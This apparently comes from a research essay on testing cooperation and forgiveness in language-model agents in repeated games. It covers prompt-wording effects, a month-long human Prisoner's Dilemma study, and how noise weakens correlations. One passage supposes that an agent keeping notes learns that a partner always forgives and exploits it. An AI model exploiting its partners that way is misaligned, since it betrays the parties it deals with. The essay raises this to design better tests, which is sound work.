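Small changes to the prompt add to the problem. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* compares agents given the same strategic persona in different formats. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of their moves when both read a plain version and in 23.0% when both read a more descriptive one, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. When GPT-5.2 played four fixed programs instead, the same change in wording shifted its cooperation by only 27.1 points on average.

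The effect was also larger between two models than against a fixed program for Claude Haiku 4.5, by 46 points, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, by 29 points. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 9 points smaller. Part of the increase may occur because two matched agents both receive the new wording, while a fixed program plays as before. Retaliation could also magnify a small change, because one agent's extra defection gives the other a reason to defect.

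The wording of the persona mattered most. Different descriptions of the game changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and different layouts of the game's history changed it by up to 6.2 points.

The study didn't measure recovery time, so we don't know how prompt wording affects it. A firm's safest course is to test the agent with the exact prompt it will use. A researcher should repeat the test with two or three harmless rewordings of the prompt. If these change the predicted recovery time more than switching to another model does, the forecast depends on the prompt as much as on the agent.

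### Learning over a month

Most laboratory studies of cooperation last an hour or two, which leaves little time for people to learn. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same people play online on 20 consecutive weekdays. Each day they played 20 ten-round games, each with a new random partner. Of the 113 who began, 94 completed the experiment, and they made 374,251 decisions in all.

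Everyone knew when a game would end, so players could earn more by defecting just before their partner did. Over the first week, the first defection came earlier and earlier in the game, then stopped shifting around day 7. About 40% of the players always cooperated until their partner defected, although this cost them money on every day but the first. Two such players met in about 16% of games (0.4 × 0.4), which fits the 15–20% of games that had no defection.

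Mao and colleagues conclude that a single session would have substantially overestimated the number of conditional cooperators in their month-long experiment. Many more people looked like conditional cooperators on the first day than later, and some of them stopped cooperating conditionally after repeatedly losing in the final rounds. A short study can also underestimate long-run cooperation. An earlier experiment followed more than 200 students for 20 to 30 games, found that cooperation was slipping, and projected that it would eventually fall to zero, but overall cooperation in the month-long experiment stayed above 84%. The payoffs may explain some of this difference, because Mao and colleagues chose values that favour cooperation.

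Cooperation also rose overnight. In the ninth round, it was 17.2 points higher in the first game of a new day than in the last game of the day before. If agents that start each day with a fresh prompt behave similarly, a simulation that runs 20 days of games back to back might miss this kind of effect.

The experiment measured when defection began, and participants changed partners every ten rounds, so no conflict between two partners could last longer than that. The result also applies only indirectly to AI agents, because a language model doesn't learn from one deal to the next unless its software keeps a record. But an agent that keeps notes could learn that a partner always forgives and start to take advantage of it. A test of two agents that have just met can't detect that. The researcher could repeat the short test after 50 and 100 rounds of trade to see whether the scores change.

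A forecast for one model may also not hold for another from the same developer. In Affonso's data, Anthropic's cheaper Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, while Anthropic's more expensive models cooperated about 70% of the time.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Suppose the short test really does measure something that matters, and true forgiveness has a correlation of 0.6 with true recovery time. The researcher will see a weaker correlation, because both measurements are noisy. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between the agents or pairs. With a reliability of 0.8 for the test and 0.4 for the recovery times, the expected correlation is

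0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.34.

The test then appears to explain 12% of the variation in recovery time instead of 36%, and someone might discard it as useless.

Recovery times are probably noisier than test scores, because the length of a single quarrel depends so much on luck. In a group of pairs split equally among forgiveness rates of 0.66, 0.46 and 0.21, real differences between the pairs account for only 22% of the variation in recovery time if the researcher records one quarrel per pair. Even a perfect test would then have a correlation of just 0.47 with recovery time. Averaging ten quarrels per pair raises the share due to real differences to 74% and the highest possible correlation to 0.86.

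The test can be much more precise. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the largest standard error for any model's game score was about a quarter of the standard deviation of scores across models, which implies a reliability of at least 0.94.

If the researcher knows both reliabilities, dividing 0.34 by √(0.8 × 0.4) gives the true correlation of 0.6. That figure is right for a scientist who wants to know how closely forgiveness and recovery are related, but too high for a firm that has to choose an agent using the noisy test. Correcting only for the noise in the recovery times gives 0.54, which is the correlation between the firm's test and the average length of an agent's conflicts.

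Noise also increases the number of pairs a study needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, a researcher needs about 20 pairs if the correlation is 0.6 and about 66 if it is 0.34. Planting several provocations in each pair would reduce the noise without adding pairs, but the later conflicts may not be fair repeats of the first, because a language-model agent may still have the first one in its prompt. The researcher could avoid this by running the same pair several times from a clean start, with one provocation in each run.
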